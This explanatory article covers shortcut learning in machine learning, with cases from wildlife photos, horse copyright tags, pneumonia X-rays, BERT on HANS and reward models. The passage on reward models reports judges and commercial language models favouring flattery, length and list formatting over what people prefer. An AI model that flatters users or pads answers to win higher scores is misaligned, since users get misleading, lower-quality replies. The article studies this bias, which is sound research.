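# How AI systems generalise patterns differently from humans

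## Why the same examples can teach different rules

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs from examples. To get a program that tells cows from camels, a developer collects photographs, labels each one "cow" or "camel", and runs an algorithm that searches for a procedure that reproduces those labels. Generalisation is applying that procedure to photographs outside the collection. People generalise from examples too, but a person and a program can agree on every photograph in the collection and disagree about the next one because they have learned different rules. People judge a system by the cases they have checked, and they can easily assume that it gets those cases right for the same reasons a person would.

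### Classifiers, features and training

A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. It chooses the label based on the input's features. A feature is any property that a program can compute and use to make a decision, such as the outline of an animal, the average colour of the bottom half of a picture, or the brightness of one pixel. Some features have no name, and a feature can be useful to a program even if no person could see it.

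Many classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes how training sets these numbers. The developer chooses the network's layout (its architecture), and the parameters start at random values. The network takes in a training example and produces a prediction. A loss function measures the mismatch between the prediction and the correct label, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Training repeats this across the whole training set until little error remains. The procedure includes no definition of the categories, such as what a cow is, so the network can learn to use any feature that reduces the error.

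### Four pictures and two rules

Suppose the training set has four pictures, two of cows on grass and two of camels on sand. A system could learn a rule that sorts them by the animal or one that sorts them by the ground.

| Picture | Correct label | Rule "animal" | Rule "ground" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass (training) | cow | cow | cow |
| Cow on grass (training) | cow | cow | cow |
| Camel on sand (training) | camel | camel | camel |
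| Camel on sand (training) | camel | camel | camel |
| Cow on sand (new) | cow | cow | camel |

Both rules classify the four training pictures correctly, so the loss function gives them the same score. Adding a million more photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand would not change that. The scores would differ only if the training set included a picture of one animal on the other's usual ground, such as a cow on sand.

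The example comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which presents it as a thought experiment: a network trained on such photographs fails on cows at the beach, and its developers realise that it has been sorting green landscapes from beige ones. It has since come to be treated as a finding. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024), for instance, describes it as an experiment that Arjovsky and colleagues carried out. The real observation behind it involves only three cow photographs, which illustrate the problem but don't measure it. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows them with the top five labels that a commercial image-tagging service gave each. The service labelled the cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one cow by the sea it returned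 labels such as "water" and "beach" but no animal, and for another the closest label was "mammal".

### Why examples alone never settle the rule

The tie in the table also occurs with larger datasets. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a short counting proof. If there are $n$ possible inputs and $k$ possible labels, and a learner sees the correct label for $m$ of the inputs, then exactly $k^{n-m}$ functions agree with everything it has seen. For any unseen input, these functions divide evenly among the possible labels, with $k^{n-m-1}$ functions for each.

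Two animals and two kinds of ground make four combinations, but the training pictures show only cows on grass and camels on sand. A rule can label each of the other two combinations either "cow" or "camel", so $2^{2}=4$ rules fit the training pictures. The first uses only the animal, and the second uses only the ground. The third gives "cow" only for a cow on grass, and the fourth gives "cow" for anything with either a cow or grass in it. For a cow on sand, the first and fourth rules give "cow" and the other two give "camel".

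Ebtekar and colleagues also give a numerical example. A learner must find a function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. It sees that 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict where 0 maps. Nearly anyone would guess 0, using the rule $f(x)=x$. But about 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, including roughly 15 quintillion for each possible answer. One is $f(x)=x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, with the arithmetic wrapping round at 19. The added term is zero only at the three observed points, and the function maps 0 to 9.

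Preferring the simple formula to the contrived second one may be good advice, but the preference has to come from somewhere other than the three observations, and "simple" needs a definition. A preference for polynomials of low degree picks out $f(x)=x$ here, but it does very badly on "round down to the nearest ten", which most people would also think simple. A learner also can't justify its preference purely by what has worked before. When Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same count to a sequence of whole problems, past problems leave the next one just as open.

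The count treats every function as an equal candidate, but real data have structure, and both animals and machines do learn. Still, the examples alone can't determine which rule a learner picks. Whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the examples is its inductive bias. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) traces this usage to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 used "bias" for any basis for choosing between generalisations other than consistency with the training data. Geirhos and colleagues use the term slightly more broadly, counting the training data as a source of inductive bias, along with architecture, loss function and optimiser.

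### What tests can and cannot separate

A low training error is weak evidence that a model will do well on new examples, so developers hold some examples back from training and test on those. They usually do this by splitting one collection at random. The result is an in-distribution test, in which the examples come from the same source as the training data. An out-of-distribution test uses examples from a source that differs in some way, such as data from another country, images from another camera, or pictures of cows at the beach.

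A random split of the cow and camel photographs puts further pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand into the test set, so both rules pass again. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives this as the reason average accuracy tends to overstate how well a model will generalise. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that a random split also discards useful evidence. Their example is MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The original data came from different writers under different conditions, and the people who prepared MNIST shuffled the data so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. After that, nobody can see which patterns held for every writer. If a developer kept cow photographs from two countries separate, and 80% of the cows were on pasture in one country and 90% in the other, the difference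 would hint that pasture isn't what makes something a cow.

The core feature, here the animal, defines the task as people intend it. A spurious feature, here the ground, correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't define it. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change.

Geirhos and colleagues place shortcuts within nested classes of decision rules. They illustrate these classes with a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right.

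- The widest class contains every possible rule, most of them useless. Answering "star" whenever the image contains a white pixel is one, since moons have white pixels too.
- Inside it are the rules that fit the training set. Some fit only the training set: they depend on details peculiar to those images and fail on fresh ones from the same source, which is known as overfitting.
- A smaller class also passes an in-distribution test. Here it includes at least three rules, which go by shape, by location, and by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller).
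- The innermost class also holds out of distribution. Once size and location vary freely, only shape is left.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a plain three-layer network on this task. It did well on new images with the familiar layout but dropped to random guessing when they moved the objects elsewhere, because it had learned location. *Shortcuts*, a plain-language account by three of the same authors in the online magazine The Gradient, concludes that there was no reason to expect the network to prefer shape or location, since both were equally valid in training. That is right about the data but too strong about the network, because something did tip it towards location. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors all over an image, could not have taken this shortcut. A network with a different architecture has a different inductive bias,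 so it can learn a different rule from the same pictures.

The innermost class is less clearly defined than the diagram suggests. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that no rule holds on every conceivable distribution, because one can construct data that breaks any correlation. Researchers who ask for out-of-distribution generalisation rarely specify which distributions they mean. In practice, the phrase means that a rule still works after changes that people think should make no difference. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that the intended solution is in the eye of the beholder.

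### Equal scores and salience

If several rules pass the same test, we can't tell from a good score which one a system used. Geirhos and colleagues think people forget this most easily when the system scores about as well as a human. They describe a "same strategy assumption", in which it seems natural that a network uses shape to recognise objects because people do, and the network recognises them about as well.

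Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to run a maze by telling apart very similar colours, despite having poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared when the experimenters controlled for smell. This is an anecdote based on one researcher's recollection, but the star and moon network shows the same problem under controlled conditions. Psychologists who compare species have a rule for such cases, known as Morgan's Canon after Lloyd Morgan's 1903 formulation, that an animal's behaviour should not be explained by a higher mental process if a lower one would account for it. Geirhos and colleagues propose a similar rule for machine learning, that nobody should credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain the result. This rule sets the burden of proof but doesn't show that any particular model uses a shortcut. A high in-distribution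 score is equally good evidence for every rule that would produce it, including the intended one, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that networks can acquire high-level abilities.

People find the alternative rule hard to think of partly because of salience, which is how readily a learner, human or machine, picks up a feature and relies on it. For people, shape is highly salient in the star and moon pictures, and $f(x)=x$ is so salient in the number problem that other rules look like tricks. A network has no such impression of what is obvious, so salience for a machine means how readily training arrives at a rule that uses the feature. Researchers can observe this by testing on inputs where features conflict, like the cow on sand.

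Salience differs from predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the correct label in the training data. The animal and the ground are equally predictive in the four pictures, so if a network relies more on the ground, something other than predictivity must be the cause. One candidate is availability, which is how easily the model can extract a feature from the input. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) introduces a difference in availability into a synthetic version of the cow and camel problem by making the background signal 100 times larger than the animal signal.

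### Shortcut, spurious correlation, Clever Hans, confounder

Researchers have studied this problem under several names, often without reading one another's work. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) organises the vocabulary into a taxonomy, mainly by separating properties of the data from the behaviour of the model. A dataset contains a spurious correlation when a feature irrelevant to the task correlates with the label, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on that correlation. A dataset can therefore contain many spurious correlations that a given model never uses.

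In this scheme, spurious correlations are either world-induced or sampling-induced. World-induced correlations also exist outside the dataset. Waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds do, so even a fair sample of bird photographs would link waterbirds to water. Sampling-induced correlations come from how someone gathered the data, as when every waterbird picture happens to carry a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does. Better data collection can remove the link to signatures but not the link to water. Which feature is spurious also depends on the task. If the aim were to sort pictures by habitat, the water would be relevant and the bird would be spurious.

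"Clever Hans behaviour" is named after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reading his questioners' faces, and couldn't answer when he couldn't see them. Steinmann and colleagues treat the term as equivalent to a model's use of a shortcut. "Confounder" is used less consistently. In causal analysis it means a common cause of two things. For example, a bird's build and abilities influence where it lives and also determine whether it counts as a waterbird, so habitat and label are correlated. Many machine learning papers use the word loosely for the spurious feature itself, which in this example would be the water, an effect of the confounder. Steinmann and colleagues recommend keeping the word for the causal sense.

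Even "spurious" has no agreed formal definition, and the proposed definitions disagree about the four pictures. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, require a spurious attribute to be non-predictive of the label. Steinmann and colleagues object that a correlation can be perfect and still spurious. The ground in the four pictures is an example. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that adds information about the answer beyond what the core feature carries during training, but not once the model is in use. Read strictly, this definition also excludes the ground in the four pictures, because anyone who knows the animal already knows the label. It better fits messier data, where the animal is half hidden and the grass helps predict the label. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary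 Game Theory Perspective* (2026) still describes the field as lacking a unified definition of a shortcut feature.

Statisticians use an older definition, in which a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other. Tidal range and the brightness of the night are spuriously correlated in this sense because the phase of the moon drives both, yet either would predict the other reasonably well. Machine learning researchers seldom use the term this way. Bell and Wang examined 287 papers and found that only 12 (4%) relied on a causal definition. The reasons given for calling a correlation spurious were that it fails to generalise (44% of papers), is irrelevant to the task (36%), could cause harm (28%) or wouldn't be used by a human (18%). Some papers gave more than one reason.

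## Documented cases of models relying on spurious features

Researchers have two main ways to show that a trained model relies on a spurious feature. They can edit that feature and leave the rest of the input unchanged, or they can test the model on out-of-distribution data in which the feature no longer correlates with the label. Editing gives cleaner evidence because out-of-distribution data usually differs in several other ways too.

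### Photographs

Besides its three cow pictures, *Recognition in Terra Incognita* contains a full experiment on animals and backgrounds. Beery and colleagues used camera traps, which stay in one place and take pictures when heat or motion triggers them. Their dataset has 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, and the classifier had to recognise 15 kinds of animal, such as bobcats and coyotes. Each camera records nearly the same background every time, and each location has its own mix of species, so the background is a useful clue to the animal.

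A network trained on pictures from ten locations made errors on 19.06% of images taken at those locations on other days, and on 41.04% of images from nine new locations. The mix of species was similar in both tests, so it probably doesn't explain the higher error rate at the new locations.

Beery and colleagues also trained and tested a classifier on pictures cropped to the animal. Its error rate rose from 8.14% at familiar locations to 19.56% at new ones. Cropping halved the gap, from about 22 percentage points to 11, which suggests that the background caused much of the failure. It is uncertain whether the background caused all of it, because the locations also differed in lighting, camera type and viewing angle, and a crop still contains some background.

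Earlier work had rarely looked for this problem. Most automated systems for camera traps had used the same locations for training and testing, according to *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019). Researchers still treat the problem as open. *WildIng* (2026), for example, pairs the Terra Incognita images with pictures from the African savanna to test recognition across regions.

The evidence about the horse classifier comes from edited images. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises the edge patterns in small patches of a picture and applies a linear rule to the summary. On horses, the network's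 average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks horse pictures above the others) was 81.60%, almost the same as the Fisher vector classifier's 80.45%.

Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to see what each model was using. This method works backwards from a model's output score and divides it among the input pixels. A heatmap of these shares shows which parts of the picture counted most. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag. Researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

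The classifier no longer detected a horse when Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the tag from a horse picture, and it detected one when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow. This is strong evidence that the tag could determine the classifier's answer. The edits don't show how much of the 80.45% depended on the tag, because they were made to individual pictures and most horse pictures had no tag. For many of the untagged pictures, the classifier relied on hurdles and other show-jumping equipment. It recognised boats by the water beneath them, and labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane".

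Erasing the tag left the neural network's answer unchanged. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute this to its earlier training on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection of photographs, before they fine-tuned it (trained it further) on PASCAL VOC. But the network relied on a different shortcut for aeroplanes. The software had padded the edges of each picture to make it square, and the network recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes another deep network, trained on the same photographs, that did not ignore the tag, as its heatmap for a horse picture gave the tag high relevance.

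Newer architectures are still susceptible to this kind of failure. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) planted artificial cues in training images, then tested models with and without them. Vision transformers, a more recent design than convolutional networks, made almost no use of the images' real content when a cue was available, particularly if they had no information about each patch's position in the image. Convolutional networks resisted the cues somewhat better when training changed their parameters in small steps. Because the researchers planted the cues, the experiment measures how susceptible these models are to shortcuts, not how often they take them in ordinary use.

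### Medical scans

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained convolutional networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They kept X-rays from Indiana University's network of hospitals as an external test set. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%), so knowing which hospital an image came from helped greatly in predicting the diagnosis.

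The performance measure was AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new patients pooled from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

Much of the difference comes from pooling patients from the two training hospitals. When Zech and colleagues tested the same network on each hospital separately, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The combined score can exceed both because it includes comparisons between a sick patient at Mount Sinai and a healthy one at NIH, which a model can usually get right by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

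Another network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but the network could also identify the hospital from other parts of the image. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

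They then tested the shortcut directly by building five training sets that differed in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Each set had 10,000 patients per hospital and the same overall rate of pneumonia.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the two training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
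| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became more predictive of the diagnosis, the network performed better at the hospitals it was trained on and worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia. Networks trained at a single hospital also did not score significantly worse in Indiana than at that hospital.

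Training at one hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues learned only later, by looking through the images, that the emergency department's X-rays were stored with light and dark reversed.

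*Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) describes a similar failure in a model for COVID-19 lung scans, whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on another dataset. According to the paper, datasets that take infected and healthy scans from separate sources are especially likely to contain such clues.

In a more recent case, the spurious feature was the patient's sex. Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, trained two kinds of network to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people using three-dimensional MRI scans of the brain. After checking that networks could also identify sex and race from such scans, they built training sets in which most scans from one sex showed Alzheimer's disease and most from the other were healthy. They reversed this pattern in the test set. For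 comparison, they trained baseline models on data where the balance of the sexes was about the same in training and testing.

Performance dropped significantly when the link between sex and diagnosis reversed, and it dropped more for recognising Alzheimer's disease than for recognising healthy brains. Achara and colleagues show the size of the drop in a chart but don't state it in the text. A similar experiment with race produced a smaller drop, but the dataset had few Black participants, so the researchers could not make the imbalance as strong.

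A drop of this kind has two possible causes. The network may have used sex as a clue to the diagnosis, or it may have had too few training examples of, say, women with Alzheimer's disease to recognise the disease in them. Achara and colleagues tested for the first cause by using heatmaps to rank brain regions by importance, then checking whether the regions that gained importance under biased training were also the ones that networks used to identify sex. The two rankings correlated at between 0.59 and 0.85 across the sex experiments. However, both rankings measured change from the same baseline, which can itself produce a correlation, and a test that allowed for this gave a significant result in only three of the six comparisons for sex and race. The evidence for a sex shortcut is therefore good, but less direct than evidence from edited images would be.

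The experiment shows that current types of medical network can use demographic shortcuts when the training data contain them. It doesn't show that a diagnostic system in a hospital has done so, because the researchers deliberately created the imbalance. Preparing the scans can also introduce a shortcut. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) traces one to the step that removes the skull from the image.

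### Text

In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge." A system could get this right by understanding who paid whom, or by noticing that every word of the second sentence appears in the first. The word-overlap rule fails if the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge."

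McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, had reason to expect models to assume that one sentence entails another whenever the second reuses words from the first. In MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs, they found 2,158 examples that supported this overlap rule and only 261 that contradicted it. They built a test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs that all have this overlap. Only half the pairs are entailments, so a system that relies on overlap should get those right and the rest wrong.

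BERT, then among the best language models, did almost exactly that. It scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS pairs that were entailments it scored between 95% and 99%. For the others, McCoy and colleagues report three figures, depending on how the words overlapped:

- 16% when the second sentence reused words in a different arrangement
- 4% when it copied an unbroken run of words
- 16% when it copied a complete clause

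Guessing would have given 50%. When the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", BERT got none right.

Some HANS sentences are hard for people too. Crowd workers averaged 76% accuracy and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so their mistakes did not follow the overlap rule.

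These results concern models from 2018 and 2019 and can't be applied to current large language models without a new test. In these newer systems, the best-documented shortcuts involve judging the quality of text. A reward model scores a chatbot's responses. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which people have marked the one they prefer, then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well. They also use general-purpose language models as graders. Both kinds of model should judge how good a response is, but features such as length and formatting often accompany good responses.

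Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested four reward models and three commercial language models on pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user or vagueness. A language model rewrote each response to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions had been rewritten. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

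The reward models chose the response with lists in 89.5% of cases and the wordier response in 60.1%. Across all five features, their choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. They disagreed with people only around 15% of the time about lists, which people also liked, but more than half the time about jargon and vagueness, where disagreement was greatest. The commercial models had a separate bias towards flattery, choosing it in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. Each pair had only three judges, so some of the measured disagreement is probably noise, but chance differences between judges would not explain a consistent lean towards one feature.

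Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of the problem to the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 examples, people preferred the response with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two responses used one. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The models generalised these modest patterns into a preference that people didn't share. On the rewritten pairs, a feature's presence had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's choice but −0.12 with the human choice.

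*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures how much accuracy can depend on a preference for more informative answers. It tests models that compare two answers to a question about an image. In the original data, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in only 32% of cases, and the models scored above 65%. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, so that favouring the more informative answer no longer helped, accuracy fell to slightly above chance.

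Reward models still tend to score longer responses higher, even though developers know about this bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.27 to 0.37 between reward and response length, including in models whose training was meant to remove the bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) also finds a positive correlation with length in language models used as graders. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text among the features that can raise a score.

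Length is harder to classify as spurious than a copyright tag, since a longer answer is sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier work where two methods of reducing reward models' preference for length also made the models agree less with human choices overall. A correlation between reward and length therefore suggests that a model relies on a spurious feature but doesn't prove it. Bharadwaj and colleagues have stronger evidence because they compare the models with people on pairs that differ in one feature.

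### Why test scores missed the shortcuts

BERT's score on the MNLI test did not show whether it was using word overlap, because very few sentences in the test broke the overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues largely removed the shortcut by retraining BERT with 30,000 additional sentence pairs similar to those in HANS. Its HANS score rose to nearly 100%, but its MNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues found something similar when they retrained reward models to rely less on the five features they had studied. Conflict with human judgements fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while performance on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, stayed about the same. In the pneumonia experiments, an ordinary test was misleading because a stronger shortcut produced a higher score.

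Researchers had to suspect a particular feature before they could expose most of these shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues designed HANS around word overlap, Achara and colleagues chose sex and race, and Bharadwaj and colleagues chose five features of writing style. Such tests can reveal only the shortcuts their designers think of.

The horse tag is an exception, since nobody suspected it before the heatmaps highlighted it. A person still had to look at the heatmap and recognise that a copyright tag has nothing to do with horses. But Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the aeroplane padding. They found it only with a program that grouped the heatmaps, which made an unusual pattern stand out.

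*UNMASK* (2026) automates more of the search. Its program looks for simple properties of a text that predict the label. In a dataset of human preferences, it found length and formatting patterns without being told to look for them. This step examines only the data, so it can show that a shortcut is available but not that a particular model uses it. In one part of the dataset, none of the 95 candidate features was significant, which could mean either that this part had no superficial patterns or that it had patterns the program could not describe.

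## Why training favours some features over others

Most training sets contain several features that predict the label, and a network may rely on a less reliable one even when a better one is present. This can happen because some features let the network reduce the loss sooner than others during training. The timing depends partly on how large the feature is in the input and how much computation it takes to extract, and an unreliable feature can have the advantage in both.

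### How a larger signal gets ahead

Consider a model that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. With a shortcut feature $x_s$ and a core feature $x_c$, its output is

$$f = w_s x_s + w_c x_c.$$

Both weights start at zero, and each training step changes a weight in proportion to the size of the feature it multiplies. If the shortcut is made ten times as large and nothing else changes, its weight moves ten times as far in the first step. That weight also multiplies an input ten times as large, so the shortcut's contribution to the output initially grows 100 times as fast, even though the shortcut predicts the label no better than before.

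In this model the advantage is temporary. If the loss is the squared difference between the output and the label, there is normally one best rule, and training eventually reaches it however large the shortcut is. This isn't guaranteed in networks with nonlinear steps between their layers, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

### Setting predictivity and availability separately

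In photographs, predictivity and availability are hard to separate. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, therefore built artificial datasets in which they could set each one independently. Every example has a label $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and two hidden numbers called latent features, $z_s$ for the shortcut and $z_c$ for the core feature. Each number comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on $+\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other. The sign of the number is therefore a guess at the label, and its predictivity $\rho$ is the probability that the guess is right:

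$$\rho_i = \Pr(y = \text{sign}(z_i)) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \text{erf}\left(\mu_i/\sqrt{2}\right)\right).$$

Here erf is a standard function for areas under a bell curve. Predictivity increases with the distance between the two centres. The researchers fixed the core feature's predictivity at 0.90, which requires $\mu_c \approx 1.28$, and gave the shortcut the same or lower predictivity.

The network doesn't receive $z_s$ and $z_c$ directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers in which both are mixed:

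$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c.$$

Each $w$ is a random direction of length 1, and each $\alpha$ is the feature's amplification. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut a larger part of the input without making it more informative. Hermann and colleagues varied a second aspect of availability, nesting ($\eta$). A feature with nesting $\eta$ passes through $\eta$ layers of a random nonlinear network before it enters the mixture, so the trained network has to undo more steps to recover the feature when $\eta$ is higher.

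A good classifier should make some use of the shortcut, because it does carry information. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a network used the shortcut than it should. They tested each network on a grid of 900 combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$, and scored its reliance on a scale from $-1$ (its decisions follow only the core feature) to $+1$ (they follow only the shortcut). They then subtracted the reliance of the statistically optimal classifier:

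$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}.$$

Amplifying a feature makes no difference to the optimal classifier, which can divide the amplification out. In the main experiments, the core feature had a predictivity of 0.90 and the shortcut 0.85, with a correlation of 0.6 between them within each class. With these values, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut.

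When both features had a predictivity of 0.90, trained networks with eight layers relied more on the amplified feature, the shortcut. With enough amplification, they did so even when the shortcut was less predictive than the other feature. In the example Hermann and colleagues illustrate, the shortcut bias was 0.53.

The bias also depended on the network. When the researchers kept the data fixed, at a shortcut predictivity of 0.85 and an amplification ratio of 64, the bias grew with the number of layers. Linear models, which have no nonlinear steps, were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to produce a bias. Networks also favoured a feature with no nesting over a deeply nested one with the same amplification.

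A ratio of 64 is extreme, so the depth experiment doesn't show that small differences in availability matter. The image experiments used much smaller differences.

### Object size and backgrounds

For these experiments, Hermann and colleagues drew pictures containing a circle and a square. The circle's colour gave the value of the shortcut, and the square's colour that of the core feature. They then trained ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network with 18 layers, and varied the size of the circle. When the two colours were equally predictive, the bias towards the circle increased with its size. When the shortcut was four times as available, the network was biased towards the circle even when its colour was less predictive than the square's.

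In many animal photographs, the background covers a larger area than the animal, so the same effect could help explain why networks rely on backgrounds. Hermann and colleagues tested this with Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting cut-out photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto pictures of water and land. Because the images are composites, researchers can choose how often the bird and the background match.

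Hermann and colleagues kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, ResNet-18 did better on pictures where the two matched and much worse on pictures where they conflicted. The optimal classifier was far less sensitive to the change, since the background can add little information when the bird already indicates the right answer 99% of the time.

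The researchers then altered the training pictures to change how available the background was. Networks identified more birds correctly on conflicting backgrounds when the training pictures had a larger bird, missing squares of background or a grey background. Enlarging the bird shrinks the background but also makes the core feature, the bird, more available, so the other two changes are better evidence about the background. The same changes affected a larger network already trained on ImageNet, although the earlier training seemed to help. Availability therefore depends on what a network has already learned as well as on the picture.

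### A formula for the trade-off

Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for when availability outweighs predictivity in a two-layer ReLU network. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the amplifications of two features, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the distances that set their predictivities. The direction of the bias is

$$\text{sign}\left((a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2)(a_1 - a_2)\right).$$

A value of $+1$ means the network is biased towards the more available feature, and $-1$ means it is biased towards the less available one. In either case, the network relies more on the feature with the larger product $a\mu$.

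Suppose feature 1 is a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85, so $\mu_1 \approx 1.04$, and feature 2 is a core feature with a predictivity of 0.90, so $\mu_2 \approx 1.28$. With $a_2 = 1$, if the shortcut is 1.1 times as available as the core feature, the first bracket is about $1.30 - 1.64$, which is negative, and the second is positive. The sign is therefore $-1$, and the core feature has more influence. If the shortcut is 1.5 times as available, the first bracket is about $2.42 - 1.64$, so the sign is $+1$ and the shortcut has more influence. The switch comes when the shortcut is $\mu_2/\mu_1 \approx 1.24$ times as available as the core feature.

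The same calculation gives the switching point for weaker shortcuts, with the core feature's predictivity still at 0.90:

| Shortcut's predictivity | $\mu$ of the shortcut | Availability ratio above which the shortcut has more influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| 0.85 | 1.04 | 1.24 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.52 |
| 0.70 | 0.52 | 2.44 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 5.06 |

According to the formula, a shortcut that is right only 60% of the time can outweigh a core feature that is right 90% of the time if the shortcut is a little over five times as available. These thresholds are theoretical and were not measured in the experiments.

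The derivation depends on several simplifications. It treats the network as extremely wide, so the researchers can describe training with a fixed function called a kernel. It replaces the exact ReLU kernel with a simpler quadratic one. It also assumes that the features vary very little within each class, but in the experiments their standard deviation was 1, almost as large as $\mu$.

The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Hermann and colleagues calculated how the learned function responds to a small change in each feature's availability, using successive derivatives to describe the response in finer and finer detail. The results for the two features first differed at the ninth derivative, which means the difference is minute when the changes in availability are small. The formula therefore supports the direction of the bias in the experiments but doesn't explain why it was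 so large.

### Patterns that a network learns quickly

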